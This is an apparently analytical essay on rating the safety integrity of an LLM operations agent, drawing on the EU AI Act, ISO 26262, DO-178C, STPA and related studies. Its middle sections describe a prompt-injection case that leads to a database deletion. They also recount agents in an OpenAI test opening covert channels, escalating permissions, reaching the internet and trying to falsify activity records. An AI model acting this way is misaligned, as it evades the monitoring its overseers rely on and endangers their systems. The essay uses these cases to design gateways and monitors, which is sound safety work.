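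The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as Freshfields, another law firm, quotes it. The evidence includes the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This is difficult to apply to an agent that accepts any instruction. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with this problem in several ways:

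- A provider whose system has many possible uses must describe them, and its materials must be consistent, according to Gowling WLG.
- A provider can't avoid the classification just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, Freshfields explains.
- A system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it for the listed purpose yet, according to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary.
- If several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, authorities treat them as one system. Mondaq adds that this also applies to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

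The last rule stops a provider from dividing a hiring system into harmless-looking parts. Enzai, an AI governance company, points out that a part that would be exempt by itself can lose its exemption if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. This resembles the worst-function rule, because one high-risk purpose can determine the classification of everything that contributes to it. But the classification of a ticket summariser that has no part in hiring would probably depend on how the provider defines the system.

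The Act and the military standard would give very different results for the operations agent.

| Task | MIL-STD-882E | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise support tickets | Index 4 | Probably not high-risk |
| Run commands on a shop's servers unsupervised | Index 1 | Probably not high-risk |
| Rank three job applicants | No index, because an unfair rejection isn't a "mishap" | Probably high-risk |

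The differences are partly intentional, because the Act protects people's fundamental rights, which a scale based on injuries and repair costs leaves out. But a rule based on intended purpose can easily miss accidents such as the agent deleting the customer database, which is the company's worst hazard. The Act also mostly gives a yes-or-no answer here, so it can't help the company decide whether emails need more testing than refunds.

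A manager could change the agent's classification by asking it to rank applicants, even if its model and tools stayed the same. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, says that a company that repurposes an AI system for a use in Annex III becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations. A company that wants to keep the agent out of the high-risk class therefore has to control what staff ask it to do as well as which tools it can use.

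These rules are not settled. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published the draft in May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline, and took comments until 23 June. The Act is in force, but Secure Privacy reports that a later regulation postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for uses in Annex III and August 2028 for regulated products.

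### Separating what an agent can do from what it may do

Two recent proposals would grade an agent's permission to act separately from its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has without changing its model, tools or surroundings. Its five levels describe the user's role. As the agent's autonomy increases, the user goes from an operator who directs the work to a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can only watch and press an emergency stop.

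One proposal is for an independent body to issue a certificate stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply to one set of tools and one environment, so the developer would have to renew it after, for example, connecting a new database tool. An agent's integrity level could also expire when its tools or environment change.

The level of autonomy doesn't always determine the risk. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a user's approval to do so pose similar risks if approval takes only a single click. The company's approver might approve every production command without checking it, and the agent would then be almost as dangerous as an unsupervised one.

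Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme of this kind at ExxonMobil, where they work. They grade capability from C1 to C5 and permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. Capability limits autonomy, so a C4 system can have A4 at most. If reviewers find the risk unacceptable at that level, they lower the autonomy one level at a time until it is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company doesn't deploy the system in that form.

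One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3, where a person supervises it and approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice, at A2, because engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well, and the system's outputs are hard to check independently.

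These examples show that a large company can use the scheme, but not that it prevents accidents. Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates or incidents, or compare the systems with more autonomous ones. The scheme also relies on ExxonMobil's existing questionnaires for the decisive step, judging whether the risk is acceptable, so it still needs a hazard analysis.

The distinction is useful for the operations agent because all five functions share one model but don't need the same permissions. The company could let the agent summarise tickets without supervision, require approval for large refunds, and let it suggest production commands but not run them. Zheng and colleagues expect a similar arrangement at ExxonMobil, where individual workflows in the advisory system might gain more autonomy as checks on them improve.

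Even advice needs a rating, because an engineer may run a suggested command that deletes the database. Under MIL-STD-882E, advice that could lead to a $5 million loss still has a software criticality index of 4 and requires safety tests. Permitted autonomy limits what the agent may do, while the integrity level determines how thoroughly the company must check the agent and the software that enforces those limits.

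If a customer insists on a single level, the company should give the level for the function whose failure would be most severe, among those the agent is currently allowed to perform, and attach the list of permissions. "DAL C, without access to production servers" is a claim the customer can check. The level should lapse when anyone adds a permission, even if the model hasn't changed.

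## Can an agent's functions be given separate levels?

With one level for the whole agent, the company has to build its ticket summariser to DAL A or give up the production commands. Building the summariser to DAL D and keeping DAL A for the commands would save a lot of work. Engineers already do this in cars and aircraft, where programs with different levels often run on one computer. They have to show that a fault in a lower-rated program can't make a higher-rated one fail, which is much harder to show when the functions share a language model.

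### Sharing a computer in a car

Part 9 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers both coexistence, in which elements with different ASILs share a system, and decomposition, in which redundant elements together meet a single ASIL.

By default, everything in a shared system takes the highest level that any part of it requires. The German electronics industry association ZVEI, in its *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), calls this "maximum ASIL design". In a "mixed ASIL design", each program keeps its own level, but developers need evidence of freedom from interference. ZVEI compares software without this evidence to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

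Programs can interfere with each other in three ways. The last column of the table gives hypothetical counterparts in an agent.

| Type of interference | In a car's computer | A typical protection | In the operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One program overwrites another's data | Hardware blocks writes outside a program's own area | Text from one task stays in the notes that another task uses |
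| Timing | One program keeps the processor busy, so another runs late | A supervisor detects missed deadlines | Thousands of summaries use up the model's quota during an outage |
| Communication | A program receives wrong or missing data | A plausibility check rejects a speed that suddenly drops to zero | The agent treats a wrong summary as fact |

The mechanism that separates the programs must meet the highest ASIL in the system. It also adds complexity and can slow the software. ZVEI considers a mixed design typical when only a small part of the software is safety-related or when developers need to include software from another supplier. Both conditions apply to the company, which didn't train the language model and can't change how the model's developer trained it.

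*A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) counts QM as 0 and ASILs A to D as 1 to 4. If a hazard occurs only when several independent elements all fail, their numbers must add up to at least the hazard's number. ASIL D can therefore be decomposed into B(D) and B(D), or D(D) and QM(D). Itemis explains that the letter in brackets is the original level.

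In Parker and colleagues' example, a car loses its rear brakes if both of its batteries fail. That hazard is ASIL C, so one battery could be A and the other B. But the same two failures also disable all four brakes, which is ASIL D, so the batteries' levels must add up to 4 (counting QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4). On the researchers' rough cost scale, two elements at B cost 40 in total, while one at D and one at QM cost 50.

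According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), redundant requirements keep the original ASIL unless each achieves the safety goal by itself and developers assign them to sufficiently independent elements. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by people who helped develop the standard, reports that some car makers have applied the method in ways that aren't fully consistent with the standard.

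Independence is stricter than freedom from interference. As exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains, freedom from interference only rules out harmful cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's. Independence also rules out harmful common cause failures. Two copies of a program on separate computers may be free from interference, but they aren't independent, because both contain the same bugs.

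### Partitions and functional failure sets in aircraft

Aviation uses some of these words differently. In the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, an older edition of its guidance, "independence" means that one element's failure doesn't cause another to fail. That is closer to what the car industry calls "freedom from interference".

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, lets programs with different levels share a computer if each runs in its own partition. A program must not be able to change the code or data in another partition, and it may use the processor only during its own time slots. The software that enforces the partitions must have a level at least as high as that of any program it separates.

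Aviation's counterpart to decomposition starts from a functional failure set. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of conference slides, defines this as one or more members whose failures or errors lead to a top-level failure condition. If one member alone can cause a catastrophe, it needs DAL A. If several independent members must all go wrong to cause one, SAE International's ARP4754A guidelines let developers build either one member to DAL A or two to DAL B, with the others no lower than DAL C.

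To be independent, the members must have different functions, so that a single mistaken requirement doesn't cause errors in all of them. They must also use different hardware or software to perform those functions, so that they don't contain the same development error.

### How a support ticket can delete a database

Suppose a customer writes in a support ticket, "Your engineers told me that storage volume 14 is unused and safe to remove." The agent summarises the ticket and saves the summary to its memory. Two weeks later, an engineer asks the agent to free some disk space. The agent finds the summary and deletes volume 14, which holds the customer database.

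This is a cascading failure from a DAL D function to a DAL A function. In a car, hardware could stop the summariser from writing to the other function's memory. That wouldn't help if the agent is supposed to use its notes in later tasks. The note is in the right place and the agent is allowed to read it, but it is false. Ordinary partitioning can't block false statements while letting true ones through.

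The shared model is also a common cause of failure, because one misreading can affect several functions. Functions that share a model, context and memory therefore fail both conditions, and the company can't give them separate levels under either the car or the aircraft rules.

### Would separate copies of the model help?

The company could run five separate instances of the model, each with its own credentials, context and memory. The summariser would have no tools and couldn't write to the server agent's notes. Customers' messages would never reach the server agent, so the false claim about volume 14 couldn't either.

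The separation has to work in practice, though. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how it failed at OpenAI, where agents in different sessions of a cybersecurity test were supposed to work independently. They all used the same service for installing software packages, and in May 2026 some discovered that they could leave notes there for agents in other sessions. After heavy use stopped the service working, OpenAI rebuilt it in early July. This erased the notes, but the agents began writing messages in folder names instead. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

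These agents were trying to solve hacking challenges, so they were more likely than a ticket summariser to look for such a channel. But the company's five instances could share a package service, a log or a customer database. If the server agent reads a customer's address field while investigating a fault, a customer can put an instruction there. The company has to find every place where one instance can write and another can read, including those not intended for messages.

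If the company closes these channels, identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) don't prevent coexistence. A flaw in the weights can affect all five instances, but that is a common cause failure, which freedom from interference doesn't cover. The summariser could therefore be DAL D. Separate copies reduce the work on the less dangerous functions, but the server agent would still need DAL A, and nobody knows how to build a language model to that level.

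Identical weights matter more if the company uses a second copy to check the first, as a form of decomposition. Suppose the first copy proposes a destructive command in 1 of 100 cases, and the second fails to stop 1 in 100 of these. If their errors are independent, 1 case in 10,000 gets through. But if half of the destructive commands come from confusing text that misleads both copies, about 1 case in 200 gets through, 50 times as many.

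Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call it naive to multiply the failure rates of diverse AI systems in this way. Diverse systems are generally more reliable than a single one, but some situations are hard for every system to interpret, and there is no feasible way to validate that their failures are independent. This argument applies even more strongly to two copies of the same model.

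Using models from different companies would probably help, but their training data can overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that Grok, a model from xAI, once refused a request about malware because it went against OpenAI's policy. Presumably, Grok's training data included text written by OpenAI's models. A company could reasonably use a second model to catch mistakes, but it has no basis for using two DAL B models to meet a DAL A requirement.

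### Putting the level on the gateway

The main alternative is to assign a low integrity level to the model and a high one to the tool gateway. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "dependability" perspective, as opposed to the "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to show that the AI itself is reliable. In the strictest version, engineers do not rely on the AI behaving well and surround it with guards, which are simpler software that they fully understand.

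They prefer understanding a system to testing it because testing alone takes too long. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is about even. Showing by testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would therefore take roughly 115,000 years. Engineers can instead examine every path through a small gateway, but they can't do this for a language model.

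The clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set part of the airspace. An AI flies it, while a conventional navigation system acts as a guard, checking its position and taking over if it crosses the boundary. This check doesn't depend on why the AI chose a particular route. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system "assuredly guarded". In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the guard also depends on AI, as when a self-driving car's safety check uses the same AI-generated picture of the road as the software it checks. If that picture leaves out a pedestrian, the guard will approve a route that would hit them.

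The company's gateway could have the same weakness. If it relies on the agent to report whether an order already has a refund, it will repeat any mistake the agent makes. It has to look up the order in the payment system instead.

In automotive notation, the gateway is rated D(D) and the model QM(D). The gateway must therefore achieve the safety goal by itself, however badly the model behaves.

The aircraft rules are stricter. For a catastrophic failure such as losing the customer database, every member of the functional failure set would need at least DAL C, including the model. The company might avoid this by treating the model as an outside source of requests, like a customer typing into a form, and assuming that some requests will be disastrous. The remaining members would be the gateway and the protected backup, and the company could build both to DAL B instead of relying on a DAL A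 backup alone. It would have to keep the two independent, because one error could defeat both if, for example, the gateway's account could delete the backups.

Al-Refai and colleagues found a similar division of work in power grids, robotics and communication networks. In power grids, for example, a language model interprets the operator's request and conventional software does the calculations. They consider agents most trustworthy when a component that engineers can verify carries out the action. But they warn that this only partly closes the gap between reasoning and safe action, because developers rarely test that step independently against an adversary.

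### A refund cap that software can check

Refunds suit this approach well. Suppose the gateway allows one refund per order, with limits of $200 per refund and $2,000 a day. The agent issues about 17 refunds a day. If they average $40, the daily total is about $680, well below the daily limit.

Without the cap, the worst credible loss was $200,000, which is major and requires DAL C. With the cap, and with staff who compare refunds with orders once a week, the agent can pay out at most $14,000 before someone notices. That loss is moderate on the company's scale, so the model's part of the function needs only DAL D. The gateway must meet DAL C instead, because if the cap fails, the full $200,000 is at risk.

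Even a simple cap can contain a serious error. Suppose the agent has already paid out $1,950 today, and 100 requests for $50 each arrive at once. If the gateway checks them all before updating the total, every request will appear to fit under the cap, and the company will pay out another $5,000. DAL C gives the developers a reason to look for such cases, and they can prevent this one by making the gateway process refunds one at a time.

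The cap limits the damage but doesn't make each refund correct. It can also block valid refunds on a busy day, such as after a product recall, and the company would then need staff to handle them.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing such interruptions with several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if the others fail. The company could use a second language model to query odd refunds before they count towards the cap. It wouldn't need to prove this model reliable, because the cap would still limit the loss.

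### A misleading email that no rule can catch

Now suppose a customer asks whether she can return an opened blender. The agent emails back, "Yes, you have 60 days," but the company accepts only unopened blenders, and only for 30 days. The email goes to the right person and contains no private data. The gateway can check both of those facts if its data labels are correct, so it would let the email through despite the wrong answer.

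To catch the mistake, a guard would have to interpret the question, find the relevant policy and determine what the reply promises. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that general rules such as "be honest" require a guard with an accurate model of the world, and that software without AI probably can't build one. In their example, a guard for an AI system that rewrites text may be unable to distinguish a language learner from a plagiarist. A guard that uses AI might catch many misleading emails, but it would provide only weak assurance.

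The company could instead change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need AI to recognise other traffic. For emails, the equivalent would be fixed templates. The agent would choose the returns template and identify the order, and the gateway would fill in the number of days from the policy database. The agent could still choose the wrong template, but it couldn't invent a 60-day return period.

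Templates won't cover every email. If they cover half of the 1,400 sent each month, about 23 a day remain, which is few enough for someone to read. For emails that nobody reads, the gateway can limit how many the agent sends before someone reviews a sample. This wouldn't help the first customer who got a wrong answer, but it could stop the same mistake from reaching thousands.

The next table applies the same approach to all five functions.

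| Agent function | DAL without the gateway | What the gateway can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise support tickets | D | Almost nothing about the content | A summary leaves out the complaint |
| Email customers | C | The recipient, labelled private data and the number of emails | The email misleads the customer |
| Issue refunds | C | The order, the amount and the daily total | A customer gets a small refund that they aren't owed |
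| Edit customer records | C | The customer, the number of edits and whether the old value is saved | One address is wrong until someone restores it |
| Run commands on production servers | A | The command and the files it affects, if the company restricts both | A permitted restart interrupts the service |

The gateway is most useful for refunds and record edits, where the worst harm comes from repeated actions, which software can count. It is least useful for summaries, which also have the least need for it. Emails are a harder case because the meaning of a single message can do harm.

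### Small operating domains for the servers

A gateway that accepts any shell command would have the same difficulty as one that judges emails, because it can't determine in advance what every script will do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing a broad operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard. For a self-driving car in traffic, the guard could be a forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a highway, the guard could look further ahead with cameras and slow the car down. A separate detector identifies the current micro-ODD and selects the guard.

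For the servers, an engineer could choose the job from a menu. If the engineer chooses "free disk space", the gateway lets the agent delete files only in the log and temporary-file folders. If the engineer chooses "restart a service", the gateway refuses all deletions. The false note about volume 14 would then be harmless in both jobs, even if the agent tried to act on it.

The detector needs the same level as the guards it selects, because selecting the wrong guard could permit the deletion. The detector is simple here because an engineer chooses the job. If the agent could choose, it could pick the job with the loosest rules. Jobs that aren't on the list would go back to the engineers.

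### What belongs inside the boundary?

A claim about the gateway needs a clear boundary, which Lu and Bengio treat as relative. An assessor may examine a model alone, or an agent that already has its own guardrails. Once developers add more controls around that system, the combination can become a component of a larger one.

This lets the company claim that the model is DAL D and that the refund service, consisting of the model and the gateway, meets DAL C. But the company can also easily count the same protection twice. Suppose the agent's vendor includes a spending limit in its claim that the agent is safe. If the company then lists that limit as an independent safeguard around the agent, it appears to have two protections but has only one. Each claim should therefore list the components it covers.

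The gateway also has to withstand attacks by the agent. In a car, a low-rated program usually damages its neighbour by accident, but the agents at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the package service to get higher permissions and reach the public internet. The investigators also found that about 7% of the agents they examined had tested a way to falsify the command shown in an activity record. The gateway must therefore record the commands itself, and testers should attack it as an intruder would. Lu and Bengio suggest an additional monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't use the channel to influence the monitor.

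### Who rates the rater?

If the company can't list every command in advance, it could have software rate each one when the agent proposes it. Checking disk space would get a low rating and run at once, while deleting a volume would get a high rating and wait for an engineer. This seems to avoid having to give "run commands on production servers" a single level.

Lu and Bengio describe such a system. Its "Predictor", an AI model from a design called Scientist AI, estimates the likely consequences of an action without pursuing goals of its own. If an agent proposes a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. Software around the agent compares these estimates with limits that people have set. It can allow the patch, add controls, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person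 or switch to a safe fallback.

A run-time rating of this kind only determines which existing check is applied to a command. It isn't an integrity level, because by then developers can't go back and build anything more rigorously. If the strictest check is an approval screen that shows only the agent's summary, the engineer won't have the information needed to stop a dangerous command, even if it is rated correctly.

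The rater can also be wrong. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 tool calls a month, and 10 of them would do serious damage. A rater that catches 90% of the dangerous calls and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would produce about 509 alerts. Only nine would be for dangerous calls, and the tenth dangerous call would run without review. These figures are only an illustration, because Lu and Bengio give no error rates for the Predictor. Its training isn't supposed to reward it for the effects of its predictions, which should remove an incentive to mislead people, but it could still make mistakes.

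If the rater decides which commands skip the strict checks, its mistakes can be as harmful as the worst command it lets through. It would therefore need DAL A for production commands. If the rater is a language model, the company again needs a model at a level nobody knows how to reach. A second model that rates the first would need DAL A too. Bloomfield and Rushby allow guards that use AI, but they want simpler systems to guard those, until the last guard is conventional software that engineers can assure.

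The company can apply this by letting the rater add checks but never remove them. The gateway would require a tested backup and an engineer's approval for every volume deletion, whatever the rater predicts. The rater could also hold up a log cleanup that looked unusual. If the rater missed something, the fixed checks would still apply, and if it flagged too much, the main harm would be delay. The rater could then have a low integrity level. But it wouldn't save the engineers any work, because they would still have to approve every deletion, including harmless ones.

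## How well do the ratings hold up?

The company's levels depend on a few people's judgements, and another team might have judged differently. The task counts and the approver's success rate might not match how staff use the agent. The agent might also exceed the limits the analysts assumed.

### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

*Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) tested whether HARA experts agree. Twelve experts, including eight safety specialists who had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions, were asked to rate two hazardous events involving a driverless pod. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event it drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes when it shouldn't.

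The experts worked in three groups of four, and each group had to agree on its ratings. The groups rated the same two events in four 25-minute rounds, and some experts changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the organisers handed out rules that assigned a severity or controllability class to each combination of factors, such as the pod's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

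| Round | Rules? | ASILs for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | ASILs for unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two steps apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought ordinary quality management was enough to prevent the collision, while the other two wanted the second-strictest level.

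Even the agreement in the last round was partly luck. All three groups arrived at ASIL A for the unintended braking, but two rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. The severity, exposure and controllability classes must add up to 7 for ASIL A, so the third group must have chosen a lower class than the others for exposure or controllability, which offset its higher severity rating.

The organisers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than ratings for the other two factors. Controllability ratings varied more after the rules were introduced, possibly because the groups interpreted the rules differently. The rules didn't mention the type of collision, for instance, so the experts made their own assumptions about it.

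Rules can also make people agree on the wrong answer. Under these rules, the pod in some situations counted as easier to control at 11–16 km/h than at lower speeds, which is hard to believe. The organisers had told the experts not to question whether the rules were valid.

The workshop shows that experienced people with the same facts can reach ratings three levels apart, but three groups and two events are too few to estimate how often real HARAs would disagree. The experts also had little information about the pod, and they had rated both events twice before they got the rules, so practice could explain some of the later changes.

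One remedy is to have two teams rate each hazard independently. Khastgir and colleagues consider this impractical for car makers because of the time and staff it needs, but the company has only five functions to rate. If it had hired one of the three groups from the second round at random, it would have had a one in three chance of getting QM for the collision. If it had hired any two and used the higher level, it would have got ASIL C. The higher level isn't necessarily the right one, but two teams that differed by three levels would at least have had to compare their assumptions.

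Using FHA to set the level removes two of the three ratings, but the disagreement about severity remains. In the first round, one group's severity class for the collision differed by two steps from the others'.

### Narrower questions get steadier answers

People seem to agree more when they rate specific facts instead of choosing a level. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol, eight people from universities and industry rated 21 factors for each threat. The researchers then calculated a severity band from the answers. This band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

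The raters had practised on two examples, which probably helped them agree. Two people can also answer several of the 21 questions differently and still reach the same severity band. If the original rater was wrong about a threat, the others may have repeated the mistake.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports lower agreement on a question closer to controllability. Two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one step of each other in 29. Even a one-step difference can matter in HARA, where changing the controllability class by one can change the ASIL by a whole level.

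The two assessors disagreed mostly about controls that the documents described but that left no separate evidence to inspect. The company's approval step could cause the same disagreement. If its procedures require an engineer to approve every production command but the tool gateway runs commands without waiting for approval, one assessor might rate the procedure and the other the software. The company can settle this by having both assessors watch a test of whether the gateway blocks an unapproved command.

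### Repeating an STPA

STPA doesn't produce a level, so analysts agree when they find similar unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that the control structure depends on the analyst's perspective, and the rest of the analysis depends on the control structure. For the operations agent, an analyst who draws the engineer's approval as a control action will look for ways the approval can go wrong, while one who leaves the engineer out of the diagram won't.

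Even the same analyst may get a different result when repeating an analysis. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems-based methods on how consistent analysts were when they repeated an analysis and how well their results matched a reference. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

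Other comparisons are more favourable to STPA. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students used STPA and two older methods to find software safety requirements. STPA was the most effective but took the longest. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods with a benchmark analysis, and STPA performed best overall. However, only one analyst used each method, so differences in the analysts' skill could explain the result.

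Disagreement between analysts is less of a problem in an STPA than in a HARA. If two analysts find different unsafe actions in an STPA, the company can combine their lists and investigate everything on them. In a HARA, one analyst may rate a function ASIL A and another may rate it ASIL C, and at most one of them can be right.

### Language models as raters

A company without safety engineers might ask a language model for the ratings. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 HARA records from industrial car projects and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Every record concerns the same malfunction, in which the vehicle produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and other road users vary.

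Two safety engineers reviewed each record and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. Agreement was much higher than in the pod workshop, but these engineers had trained on the definitions beforehand. They were also checking existing ratings, and it is easier to accept someone else's rating than to arrive at the same one independently.

The researchers tested each model with two kinds of prompt, for 18 combinations of model and prompt. Both kinds included three worked examples, and one also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1. Missed cases and false alarms in any class lower it, and rare classes count as much as common ones. The researchers also scored a few simple rules, such as rating every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist S3.

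| Rating | Best score from a language model | Score from the simple rules | Combinations the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

Controllability was the hardest factor for the models to rate. In one record, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. A model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D. Wu and colleagues think its rating reflected how bad the collision would be and didn't account for the distance available for braking.

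That mistake would only waste money. The opposite mistake, rating a hazard QM when the engineers had given it an ASIL, would lead developers to drop all the extra safety work. The models made this mistake for 14.9% of the hazards that the engineers had given an ASIL, and for 41.0% when they had to write out their reasoning. For hazards at ASIL C, the highest level in the records, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

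Plain accuracy could hide this problem. When Qwen3.5-122B wrote out its reasoning, the share of ASILs it got right rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, the best result of any model. But the records are skewed towards QM, so a model can raise its accuracy by choosing QM more often, even if it misses more of the dangerous cases.

Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring hazards than to rating them. Their results only partly support this. The models were nearly perfect at identifying who was at risk, but the best score for describing how the hazardous event comes about was only 0.2 out of 1. In one example, a model left out that the road went downhill and that the car ahead was 33 metres away.

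The engineers' ratings are judgements too, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. But this probably doesn't explain why the models rated two-fifths of the hazards that the engineers had given an ASIL as only QM. The company shouldn't use a model's rating to lower a level, but it could use one to question a rating that seems too low.

### Language models as STPA analysts

An STPA takes so much work that automating it is tempting. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They cite two earlier studies in which at most about half of the language models' outputs were correct. They are sceptical that language models can judge severity or controllability, and think the models are better suited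 to suggesting what could go wrong.

Engineers can improve the results by checking each stage. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool in which a model first drafts a system description and requirements, then proposes hazards only after engineers have reviewed them. In a small manufacturing trial, the tool did better than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but its list of hazards was less complete than one experts made alone.

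Running the same model several times is a poor way to check whether a hazard analysis is complete. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* used models from five companies to analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. One model found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and another found 183. When the researchers repeated the analysis with four of the models, the number each model found usually varied by 12% or less. A company that ran only the first model would get a similar number each time and might think its list was complete.

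The longer list isn't necessarily better, as the repetitive output in the ARGOS evaluation showed. It is also hard to measure how much two lists overlap. The tool's first method compared labels and gave 100% disagreement when the models used different names for the same controller. Its improved method, which compared words, still had a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than a method that compared meanings.

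The description of the system also affects the result. The researchers had the tool analyse itself using three descriptions of the same components, then checked each analysis for eight principles for governing such a tool. The analysis based on the 490-word description contained all eight, the one based on the 66-word description contained four, and the one based on the 227-word description contained three.

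No practising safety engineers have scored these analyses independently, so their stability isn't evidence that they are correct. The company could use two different models to suggest hazards and have its engineers review the combined list.

### What would justify a C1 rating?

Suppose the company wants to give a C1 rating to the engineer who approves production commands. The 99% threshold for C1 is a percentage of people, but three approvers are too few to measure that, so the company has to measure the share of dangerous commands they stop.

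The company can't get this figure from the approval log. If the engineers approved all 120 commands last year, the agent may have proposed nothing dangerous, or the engineers may have stopped reading the commands. To get the figure, the company has to plant dangerous-looking test commands that the gateway will never run.

A few tests prove little, because an engineer who stops only 90% of dangerous commands has a 73% chance of stopping three in a row. The chance of stopping *n* in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 29 tests. For an engineer who stops 99%, the chance falls below 5% at 299. The next table gives the number of tests needed for 95% confidence that the engineer meets each threshold, if the company plants one test a month among the ten real commands.

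| Class | Tests needed with no misses | Time needed | Tests needed with one miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 (at least 90%) | 29 | 2.4 years | 46 | 3.8 years |
| C1 (at least 99%) | 299 | 25 years | 473 | 39 years |

The company could plant 299 tests in a month, but then nearly every command would be a test and the engineer would soon notice. The result would show how well the engineer catches mistakes when expecting them, not during normal work. The tests also have to resemble real mistakes, including commands whose wording doesn't reveal the danger.

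For production commands, C2 is therefore the best class that the company can realistically support with tests, and C3 is the right choice until it has run them. It could test approvers faster on more common tasks. If staff approved all 1,400 monthly emails and the company added 14 test emails a month (1%), it would have 299 results in under two years.

Exposure is easier to measure because the gateway logs every task, but the company has to count all production tasks, not only those in which the agent did something irreversible. Suppose that engineers gave the agent 120 production tasks last year and it permanently deleted something in three of them. With S3 and C3, counting all 120 tasks gives E3 and ASIL C, while counting only the three with deletions gives E2 and ASIL B.

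The company should use 120, because the agent could delete live data during any of these tasks, even if the engineer only asked it to check disk space. An unwanted deletion is the failure, and a low failure rate mustn't reduce the integrity level. The record of deletions is more useful for checking severity, because it shows what the agent has been able to destroy.

### When the assumed limits are wrong

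The PocketOS deletion and OpenAI's cybersecurity test show how a careful rating can be wrong because of a false assumption about what an agent can reach. An analyst who counted on PocketOS's backups would have rated severity too low, even with a better estimate of how often the agent worked on the database.

A HARA-style rating of OpenAI's test could have gone wrong at the severity step, because it would have relied on the agents' supposed isolation. An analyst who assumed that the agents couldn't affect anything outside the test would conclude that no outsider could be harmed and rate severity S0, which gives QM whatever the exposure and controllability classes are. That severity rating would be too low because the analyst had drawn the item's boundary in the wrong place.

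Boeing made a similar mistake in its assumptions about how 737 MAX pilots would respond. In all three cases, the analysis depended on a protection that was weaker than expected.

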